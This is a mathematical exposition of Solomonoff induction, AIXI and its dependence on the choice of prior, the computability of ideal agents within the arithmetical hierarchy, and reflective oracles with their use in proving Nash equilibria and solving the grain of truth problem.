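We would like the full list to contain exactly the computable probability measures, but no program can produce such a list, because it would have to leave out programs that get stuck. The solution is to include those programs and allow their probabilities to add up to less than one. A semimeasure is an assignment with

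ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x),

and any shortfall is the probability that the output stops after x. A program can list all the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below, and ξ is one of them.

Since every term in the sum is at least 0, the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) × ν(x).

This property is called dominance. Solomonoff's M also has it, up to a constant factor, where M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips produces output beginning with x.

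### How many errors it makes

Let μ be the true source of the sequence, and suppose that it is a computable probability measure. Dominance gives

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

Both μ(x) and ξ(x) are products of the probabilities given to successive bits, so the left side is a sum with one term for each step. Now average over the sequences that μ produces. The average term at each step is the relative entropy between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. If μ gives the next bit probability p of being 1 and ξ gives it q, Pinsker's inequality says that the relative entropy is at least 2(p − q)². Adding up all the steps gives

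expected total of (p − q)² ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2.

If the shortest program for a source is 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters), the total squared error is at most ½ × 1,000 × 0.693, or about 347, however long the sequence. On average, then, the error is 0.1 or more at no more than about 34,700 steps. If the source is deterministic, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. For each wrong guess, ξ gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2 to the total log loss, and that total cannot exceed 1,000 ln 2.

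The bound does not limit when the errors happen. A short program can print a billion zeros and then switch to ones, and the predictor will assign high probability to another zero just before the switch.

Solomonoff induction is often described as justifying Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, disputes this because the guarantee that the predictor eventually learns every computable source comes from dominance, which any mixture with positive weights has. Different weights would change only the size of the error bound for each source.

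### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined this predictor with planning to define an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis ν is now a program that takes the actions so far and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, and ξ mixes them with weights 2^−K(ν) as before. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward under ξ, assuming it will also choose the best actions later. It discounts later rewards so that the total is finite. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is uncomputable.

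### Bad universal priors

A poor choice of universal machine does limited damage to prediction. If changing the machine adds 10,000 bits to the source's complexity, the limit on total squared error rises by about 3,466, and the predictor still learns. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the damage to AIXI is not limited in this way. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that its initial beliefs were wrong.

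The main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". It assigns weight ½ to an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. It assigns weight ε/2, for some small ε, to the ordinary mixture ξ. Every hypothesis still has positive weight, so this is a valid universal prior.

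While the agent follows π, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, deviating from π is worth 0 in the first environment and at most 1 in the second, so its weighted average value is at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. For example, suppose each correctly predicted bit earns a reward of 1, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow π and score one third, although guessing at random would score one half.

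Requiring that the chosen machine can simulate a normal one with few extra bits does not exclude such priors, because the dogmatic machine needs only seven when ε is 0.01.

If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, an indifference prior can also make every policy optimal. Its machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before passing them to the environment, so the actions have no effect on what the agent expects. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

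Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under a universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses the same universal Turing machine as the agent, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For some machines, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

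Extra exploration helps. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, mention one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts on it for a while. But exploring can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent, BayesExp, must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful, and that an agent can meet the usual standard of long-run optimality by walking into a trap where its actions no longer matter.

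### A pattern the predictor can fail to learn

The error bound assumes that a program describes the source of the whole sequence. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which only some bits follow a pattern. In their example, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including the output of an uncomputable process. They proved that for some such sequences, M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1, even though the pattern is simple.

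The failure comes from the probability that M assigns to the sequence stopping. For any number n, we can build a string bit by bit. Whenever M gives one of the two continuations a probability above 2^−n, we add the other bit. Each addition lowers the string's probability by at least 2^−n, so the process must end at some string z with no continuation above 2^−n. But a short program can carry out this construction given only n, and then print nothing more, so M gives z itself a probability of at least about 2^−K(n). When n is large, this is far larger than 2^−n, so the probability M assigns to the sequence being over, given z, is close to 1.

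Joining strings of this kind produces a sequence on which M repeatedly makes this mistake. Lattimore and colleagues then write every bit twice to get their counterexample.

The problem disappears if we normalize M by dividing its probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum. The normalized version provably learns every computable pattern of this kind. M itself therefore eventually gives the correct bit a much higher probability than the wrong one, even though the correct bit's probability may not approach one. This result matters for classification, where the labels may follow a simple rule even though the images or other inputs do not. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) obtains a similar guarantee with a predictor whose probabilities always add up to one.

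### Does it explain why trained models generalize?

Mathematicians have recently taken up the theory again to study why neural networks large enough to fit almost any data still do well on new cases. In late 2025, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* included lectures on Solomonoff induction and AIXI.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that any account of generalization must include a preference that does not come from data. Suppose a function maps the integers from 0 to 18 to integers in the same range, and we have seen it map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Then 19^16 functions fit these observations, and each possible value at 0 occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help, because predicting the next function from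 the earlier ones is the same kind of problem.

One proposal is to prefer short programs for a machine that can also read everything the learner has access to, such as its software and stored data. A predictor can beat the resulting mixture by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that the predictor's code contains and the learner lacked. A predictor with next year's sports results in its code could do much better than the mixture, but nobody can write one today.

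Experiments give some support to the idea that trained networks resemble this ideal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained several kinds of network on the output of random programs. Transformers, the design behind current language models, predicted this output best, though they did worse on sequences whose lengths did not appear in the training data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) links transformer weights to prefix-free programs and derives training objectives with guarantees about compression in the limit. However, Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown networks favour short programs in general.

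Sterkenburg objects that an uncomputable ideal explains little about computable systems. Any computable predictor is an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and time limit, so calling a network an approximation doesn't distinguish it from any other method. The approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, which is success on every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half.

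Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much of the guarantee still holds when a model only approximates ξ. If the model gives every sequence at least a hundredth of the probability that ξ gives it, the log-loss bound rises by only ln 100, or about 4.6. But a network trained on a finite sample may give some sequences far less than that, and Li and Teng note that its divergence from the ideal can then be unbounded.

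Ebtekar and colleagues answer part of Sterkenburg's objection by tying the choice of machine to what the learner can use. They leave open which computable approximations work well on which data. Sterkenburg wants researchers to study that question directly, by identifying the assumptions built into each learning method and the kinds of data that suit those assumptions.

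## Ranking ideal agents by how uncomputable they are

No program computes Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's predictions or AIXI's actions, but some uncomputable things are more uncomputable than others. A program can approximate Kolmogorov complexity, for example, but no program can even approximate some other ideals. Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski independently devised the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale for such differences, in the 1940s. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, used it to rank Solomonoff induction, AIXI and several related agents.

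### Oracle machines and the jump

An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also look up, in a single step, whether a number belongs to a fixed set A. If A codes the program–input pairs that halt, the machine can decide the halting problem by looking up the answer. Nobody can build such a machine, but we can still prove what it could and couldn't do.

A machine with an oracle for a set A cannot decide which machines with the same oracle halt. The earlier proof about the halting problem still works if we list machines that use A instead of ordinary programs. The jump of A, written A′, is the set of machine–input pairs for which the machine halts on the input when it can use A. Starting with no oracle, the first jump is the ordinary halting problem, and the second is the halting problem for machines that have a halting oracle. Each jump is strictly harder to decide than the one before,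 so there is no hardest problem in the sequence.

### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks sets by the logical form of their definitions. Each definition consists of quantifiers over the natural numbers followed by a condition that a program can check. A set is Σₙ if it has a definition with n alternating quantifiers starting with "there exists", Πₙ if it has one starting with "for every", and Δₙ if it has both. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can code a pair. Quantifiers with a limit, such as "for every k below 100", don't count, because a program can try every case.

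The Σ₁ sets are the computably enumerable ones, and the Δ₁ sets are the decidable ones. By Emil Post's theorem, a set is Δₙ₊₁ exactly when a machine with an oracle for the nth jump can decide it.

To place the halting problem, write "program p halts on input x" as

∃t (p halts on x within t steps).

A program can check the part in brackets, so the halting problem is Σ₁. It isn't Π₁, because it would then be Δ₁ and therefore decidable. "Program p halts on every input" needs one more quantifier:

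∀x ∃t (p halts on x within t steps).

This condition is Π₂.

### Limit computability

A set is limit computable if some program outputs, for each number, a series of guesses about whether it is in the set, and the guesses eventually settle on the right answer. Halting is limit computable because we can run any program p and output "no" until it halts and "yes" from then on, so the guess changes at most once. But while p is still running, we can't tell whether the current "no" is final.

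Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the limit computable sets are exactly the Δ₂ sets. With a halting oracle, we can find out when the guesses have settled. For each stage k, we write a program that searches for a change after stage k and use the oracle to check whether it halts. Conversely, an ordinary program can imitate a machine with a halting oracle by assuming, at stage k, that any program that has not halted within k steps never will. The machine needs only finitely many lookups, so for large enough k they are all correct and the result settles.

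Whether a program halts on every input is not limit computable. Suppose it were, so that some procedure made a sequence of "yes" or "no" guesses about each program that eventually settled on the right answer. By the recursion theorem, there is a program p that, on input n, goes through the guesses about p from stage n onwards and halts when it finds a "no". If the guesses settle on "yes", p runs forever on every large enough input, and if they settle on "no", p halts on every input, so the guesses settle on the wrong answer in both cases.

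For probabilities and other real numbers, the program gives estimates that converge to the true value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from approximation to a precision chosen in advance. The estimates of a limit computable number eventually get as close to it as we like, but we never know how close they are.

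### The procedure

1. Write the condition that defines the agent, such as "after history h, it takes action a" or "its prediction is above q".
2. Move the quantifiers to the front, merge neighbours of the same kind and count the alternations. This gives only an upper bound, because another definition might need fewer.
3. Look for a program whose estimates settle. If there is one, the agent is limit computable, however many quantifiers the definition has.
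4. To show that the level can't be lower, show that the agent's choices would decide a problem whose level is known, such as halting on every input.

For Solomonoff's mixture M, let φ(x, k) be the total probability of the programs whose output begins with x after k steps. This estimate of M(x) never decreases as k grows, so "M(x) > q" is equivalent to ∃k φ(x, k) > q, which is Σ₁.

The prediction that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Leike and Hutter write "the prediction is above q" in two ways:

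∃k ∃m₀ ∀m ≥ m₀: φ(x1, k)/φ(x, m) > q
∀m ∃k: φ(x1, k)/φ(x, m) > q.

The first is Σ₂ and the second is Π₂, so the prediction is Δ₂. (The two formulas can disagree if the prediction is exactly q, but this doesn't affect the approximation.) The third step of the procedure is quicker. The estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both converge, and M(x) is not 0, so their ratio converges too. But the ratio can fall as well as rise, and Leike and Hutter prove that no program can approximate the prediction from one side only.

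### Where the ideals fall

| Ideal | Level | Can a program approximate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Δ₂, not computable | Yes, from above |
| Solomonoff's mixture M | Σ₁, not computable | Yes, from below |
| Predictions from M | Δ₂, not Σ₁ or Π₁ | Yes |
| M without programs whose output stops | Π₂ | Not for some universal machines |
| Nearly optimal agent that knows its computable environment | Δ₁ | Yes, to any chosen precision |
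| Nearly optimal AIXI | Δ₂, not computable for some universal machines | Yes |
| Exactly optimal AIXI | At most Δ₃, not computable | Not known in general |
| Logical inductor's prices on a given day | Δ₁ | Yes, exactly |
| Limit of those prices | Δ₂, not computable | Yes |
| Reflective oracles | At least one is Δ₂, none is computable | Yes, for that one |

"Nearly optimal" means that the agent's expected reward is always within some fixed ε of the best possible.

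AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine. If it were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. As AIXI keeps getting 0, it learns to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But deviating is worth at least w, so AIXI would eventually deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

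The expected reward from each action is limit computable. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only raise the estimated total, and dividing by the probability of the history so far keeps the result limit computable, as it did for M's predictions. A nearly optimal agent can therefore estimate each action's value to within about ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. An exactly optimal agent also has to recognize ties. If two actions have the same value, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing, so the agent's choice may never settle. Resolving ties takes at most one more level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so exactly optimal behavior is Δ₃.

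Leike and Hutter use an environment that can stop producing output to show that ties can be this hard. Their construction works for any Π₂ set, such as the set of programs that halt on every input. In that case, the environment shows the agent a program and offers two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky action gives the same reward if the program halts on a hidden, randomly chosen input, and otherwise gives nothing. If the program halts on every input, the actions are equally good, and a fixed rule for ties selects the risky one. If not, the safe action is better. The optimal agent therefore takes the risky action exactly when the program halts on every input, so the agent is not limit computable. The result depends on the rule for ties, because an agent that always took the safe action would also be optimal, and would be computable.

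This agent knows its environment, so it is not AIXI. The paper's abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but its theorems prove this only for some universal machines, and for an older definition of AIXI than the paper's own. The older definition counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter had already identified the problem with that definition in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further rewards. The older AIXI chooses the second action. Checking whether a history continues forever also takes another level, so even nearly optimal versions are only known to be Δ₃. For the same reason, M becomes harder to approximate if we remove the programs whose output stops.

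An agent that explores enough to learn can be limit computable too, as Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). They took the exploring agent BayesExp, which they expect is not limit computable, and replaced its optimal choices with nearly optimal ones. Under suitable discounting, the new agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward still goes to zero in every computable environment.

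A logical inductor is an algorithm that prices logical sentences each day, so each day's prices are computable. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that the prices converge to consistent probabilities, with probability 1 for every theorem of PA. These limiting probabilities are therefore limit computable, but they are not computable. If they were, a program could go through all sentences in order and add each one or its negation to a list, always keeping the probability of the whole list above 0. The result would be a complete, consistent theory that includes PA and has decidable theorems, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

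Reflective oracles answer questions about programs that use the same oracle, and randomize where a definite answer would be contradictory. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the original existence proof suggested that these oracles might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives one that is limit computable. Its algorithm guesses rounded answers to the first k questions and runs the relevant programs for k steps to look for conflicts. If it finds none, it moves on to k + 1 questions with finer rounding. If every guess conflicts, it backtracks. There are only finitely many rounded answers at each stage, so it backtracks to each stage only finitely often, and the answers settle.

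### Why a stronger oracle doesn't help

A halting oracle makes Solomonoff's predictor computable, because the predictions are Δ₂. But machines with a halting oracle can also generate new sequences, which the original predictor need not learn, and these machines can't compute the best predictor for the larger class. Kusum explains that this happens with every deterministic oracle A. The probabilities of the best predictor for machines that use A are limit computable for those machines, but not computable. The jump A′ makes these probabilities computable but also enlarges the class, and the new best predictor is not computable with A′.

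The reason is that Putnam's construction of a sequence that defeats a given predictor also works with an oracle. If a machine with oracle A could compute the best predictor's probabilities, another machine with the same oracle could estimate them to within 0.1 and always output the bit that looks less likely. The predictor would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 0.6^t. But dominance requires that probability to be at least the sequence's weight in the mixture, and 0.6^t eventually falls below that weight.

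Reflective oracles avoid this because they can randomize. Machines that use one can compute a best predictor for their own class.

### What the ranking says about practice

If an ideal is limit computable, an ordinary program can approximate it with estimates that eventually settle on the right answer. Otherwise, no program's estimates settle on the right answer in every case, though they may in many. The ranking doesn't measure how long the estimates take to settle. If a limit computable function had a computable bound on that time, we could run the program for that long and read off the answer, so the function would be computable. No such bound therefore exists for any uncomputable function in the table. A real agent would have to act on its current estimate without knowing whether it was any good.

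Even a computable ideal agent can be too slow to run. A nearly optimal agent in a known environment is computable, but with two actions and two possible observations per step, planning 100 steps ahead by brute force requires considering 4^100 histories, or about 10^60.

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical work. This is weaker than requiring it to be computable. AIXI is uncomputable, and people sometimes dismiss it as irrelevant for that reason, but nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable. Its allowed shortfall from optimal, ε, can also shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate, so little is lost by requiring only near-optimality.

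Approximations don't have to follow the limit procedure either. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent that, like AIXI, plans ahead using a weighted mixture of models. Its mixture covers a much smaller family of models than AIXI's, which includes all programs, and it estimates the values of actions by random sampling. It learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man, without being given the rules. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes its extension of AIXI as a theoretical model for agents built on foundation models, because both predict their own actions together with their observations. The extension's level in the hierarchy doesn't show how well it describes real systems, which has to be tested by experiment.

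## Proving that self-referring agents exist with fixed-point theorems

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle, so it is not obvious that one can exist. Its answers change what the programs do, which in turn determines which answers are correct. We need answers that are still correct once the programs have used them. Such answers are a fixed point, a value x with f(x) = x, and two theorems from topology give conditions under which a fixed point exists.

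### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

L. E. J. Brouwer proved in about 1910 that every continuous function from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

In one dimension the proof is short. Let f be a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f(0) is at least 0, so is g(0). Since f(1) is at most 1, g(1) is at most 0. A continuous function cannot go from one side of 0 to the other without equaling 0 somewhere, so g(x) = 0 for some x, and f(x) = x there. On a graph, a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal. The proof in higher dimensions is much harder.

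A discontinuous function can have no fixed point. For example, let h(x) be 1 when x is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Its graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it at x = ½, so h(x) never equals x.

Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem handles many such cases. F now assigns each x a set F(x) of permitted values instead of a single value, and a fixed point is an x that belongs to F(x). A fixed point exists if x ranges over the same kind of set as in Brouwer's theorem, every F(x) is non-empty and convex, and the graph of F is closed. The last condition means that if yₙ is permitted at xₙ for every n, and the sequences xₙ and yₙ converge to x and y, then y is permitted at x. In the example, let F(½) be the whole interval [0, 1], and leave the other values as they were. The graph now has a vertical segment at ½ that crosses the diagonal, so ½ is a fixed point. If F(½) contained only 0 and 1, it would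 not be convex, and there would still be no fixed point.

### A program that does the opposite

Let M be a program that asks an oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half. If the oracle answers yes, M outputs 0, and if it answers no, M outputs 1. The recursion theorem lets M include its own source code in the question.

| Oracle's answer | Probability that M outputs 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
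| Always yes | 0 | The answer is wrong |
| Always no | 1 | The answer is wrong |
| Yes or no, half the time each | ½ | Exactly at the threshold |

The right answer is "no" when the probability is exactly one half, but no oracle can meet that standard, because always answering "no" would change the probability to 1. We therefore require the oracle to be right only when the probability differs from the threshold, and let it answer anything when the two are equal.

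Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below ½, the oracle has to answer yes every time, which would make x equal to 1. If x is above ½, it has to answer no every time, which would make x equal to 0. If x is exactly ½, the oracle may answer yes with any probability, including ½. These permitted probabilities are the values of F in the example for Kakutani's theorem, and ½ is the only fixed point.

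The liar sentence, "this sentence is false", leads to a similar equation. If v is its truth value, then v = 1 − v, which has no solution if v must be 0 or 1, but has the solution ½ if v can be any number from 0 to 1. The diagonal lemma works for every formula, without requiring continuity, because it only supplies a sentence and doesn't show that we can give the sentence an acceptable value. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems can help show that, provided the values can vary continuously.

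### Reflective oracles

One oracle can handle every program of this kind at once, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proved. A query consists of a program M, which may flip coins and call the oracle, and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
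- If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers no.

In all other cases it may give either answer or choose at random, independently each time.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5, but it can give any answer in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the answers to switch from yes to no at a single cutoff, such as 0.4. A program can then find the cutoff by trying p = ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on, and use it as the probability that M outputs 1. In effect, the oracle divides the 0.2 probability that M never halts between the outputs 0 and 1, so that their probabilities add up to one.

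The existence proof describes an oracle by two infinite tables. One gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query. The other gives each program M a number v(M), which is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs of tables form an infinite-dimensional cube. The proof then corrects any pair of tables, however wrong, as follows.

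1. The new answer to the query (M, p) is a certain yes if v(M) is above p, a certain no if v(M) is below p, and anything at all if they are equal.
2. If M halts at its first step, the new v(M) is its output.
3. If M's first step is an ordinary one, treat the resulting state as a program N and let the new v(M) be v(N).
4. If the first step is a coin flip or an oracle call, the new v(M) is the average of v over the two resulting states, weighted by the coin's probabilities or by the old table of answers.

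The rules give each pair of tables a set of permitted corrections. This set is non-empty and convex, because each rule either fixes an entry or leaves it free between 0 and 1. The graph is also closed. If a sequence of tables converges to one in which v(M) is above p, then v(M) is above p in the sequence from some point on, so the corrected answers from that point are all yes, and their limit is yes too. Rules 2 to 4 are equations that still hold in the limit.

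Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces implies that some pair of tables is one of its own corrections. Induction on t shows that, in this pair, v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, for every t. So if M outputs 1 with probability above p, v(M) is also above p, and the oracle answers yes by rule 1. The argument for outputs of 0 is the same.

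### How Nash equilibrium falls out

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program E simulates the world with each action and outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The simulated world may contain other agents of the same kind, but each of them makes one oracle call and stops, so nothing loops for ever.

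In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The formula gives y for the first player and 1 − x for the second. If y is above ½, the oracle makes the first player choose heads, so x = 1. The second player then chooses tails, so y = 0, which contradicts y being above ½. If y is below ½, the same reasoning gives x = 0 and y = 1, which is also a contradiction. So y is ½, and x must be ½ too, because any other x would make y equal to 0 or 1.

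This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. More generally, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that agents like these play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. Game theory usually treats players as special objects listed in the game's description, but here an opponent is just part of the environment. The randomness in the strategies comes from the oracle's answers to ties.

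Unlike two FairBots, these agents defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They use causal decision theory, so E changes one agent's action while holding the other's fixed, and defecting always gives a higher payoff.

One can also construct part of an oracle from a game. Suppose there are n queries about programs that each call the oracle at most B times, and only on those n queries. Fallenstein and colleagues define a game with n(2B + 1) players in which any Nash equilibrium gives reflective answers to these queries. For the program M above, three players are enough.

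### The grain of truth problem

The agents discussed so far know each other's programs. Players who must instead learn how their opponents behave need beliefs about possible strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each responds optimally to beliefs that give positive probability, or a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

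The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues give a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who is sure that the opponent will first defect at step 10 does best to defect from step 9 onward, and that strategy is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside the class.

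Adding the missing strategies one at a time doesn't work. Adding one player's best response to the strategies the other considers possible changes the other's beliefs. This may change the other's best response, which then has to be added too. The class of all computable strategies also fails, because a best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable.

Leike and colleagues' solution is the class of strategies that a program can carry out with a fixed reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. The oracle's cutoffs turn every program's output into probabilities that add up to one, and a program can list all the strategies in the class. Another program can combine them into a mixture that gives each a positive weight, and this mixture is also in the class. The best response to the mixture is in the class too, because the agent can compare actions with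 a program like E. When two actions tie, the oracle's output determines which one is taken, perhaps at random.

Wyeth and colleagues found small errors in how the 2016 paper stated and proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supplied a proof. They also showed that the players don't need to know the others are Bayesian.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many games, no class of strategies can satisfy a list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed positive probability. The reflective class breaks this condition because one of its strategies queries the oracle, at step t, about what the t-th program would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes,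 at some step, an action to which this strategy gives probability 0.

If the players don't know which game they are playing, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players in Matching Pennies with dogmatic priors. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The second wins only a third of the time but is too afraid to try tails. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response converges to 1 in any computable game.

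The 2015 proof that reflective oracles exist is non-constructive. Leike and colleagues call their backtracking search for a limit-computable oracle a constructive proof of existence, but they cite the 2015 theorem to show that the search won't run out of candidates, as it might if no reflective oracle existed.

### Which fixed point?

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. The game has three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses at random, in which case they crash half the time. There is a reflective oracle for each of the three. Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but neither the theorem nor the definition of a reflective oracle singles out the safe equilibria.

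The drivers also agree on a side only because they consult the same oracle. This builds a shared convention into the model, although much of what one would want explained is how people come to share conventions. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify, but suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

This freedom also affects beliefs, because a reflective oracle can assign any probabilities to a program that never halts, and those probabilities enter every mixture over the class. Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability measure is computable with *some* reflective oracle, though no single oracle works for all of them. It is an open question which uncomputable measures, if any, are computable with every reflective oracle.

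### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes another oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which reduces this freedom. It answers questions about one universal mixture, whose hypotheses are programs that can consult the same mixture. Programs that never produce output contribute nothing to the mixture's predictions. But all agents must share one prior, and each can make only a limited number of oracle calls per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future.

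In this framework, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns probability q to its opponent making the same choice. Cooperating earns 2 points if the choices match and 0 if they don't, for an average of 2q. Defecting earns 1 if they match and 3 if they don't, for an average of 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above ¾.

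When such agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about these correlations. They may still be wrong about the consequences of actions they never take, and proving that their beliefs match the real correlations requires extra conditions. The paper also finds that earlier work on self-predicting agents relied on an assumption that fails for Solomonoff mixtures, namely that an unusual action does not make the agent's later choices much worse. This assumption is unnecessary for agents that plan further and further ahead.

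Kusum uses the same closure property for prediction alone. When the odd bits of a sequence are arbitrary, the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn that every even bit repeats the bit before it. Let ξ be the corresponding mixture for programs with a reflective oracle. One hypothesis copies ξ's predictions at odd positions and gives probability 1 to the repeated bit at even positions. A program with the oracle can compute ξ's predictions, so this hypothesis has positive weight in the mixture, and ξ's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most a constant. The two have the same loss at odd positions, and the hypothesis has no loss at even positions. ξ's total loss at even positions is therefore at most that constant, so its probability for the correct bit there converges to 1. If the constant is 100 bits, ξ gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at no more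 than 100 even positions.

The argument also covers patterns that specify only a probability, or a range of probabilities, for some bits. It is still open whether the normalized version of the ordinary predictor learns random patterns of this kind. Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if ξ keeps giving probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 to the next bit being 1, then in the long run between 70 and 80 per cent of those bits are 1. This holds even if an adversary always chooses the bit to which ξ gives the lower probability. In that case ξ's predictions approach one half, as the oracle's answer to M does.

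### A probabilistic truth predicate

Christiano and colleagues had used Kakutani's theorem in a similar way in 2013, in the logic that came out of MIRI's workshop. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a formula True(x) for which it proves

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D equivalent to ¬True(⌜D⌝), so the theory would prove that D is equivalent to its own negation.

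The 2013 logic has a symbol P for probability instead. Let p be an assignment of probabilities to all sentences, including those that contain P. It must obey the laws of probability, give the axioms of PA probability 1, and satisfy a reflection condition for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Such an assignment is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small.

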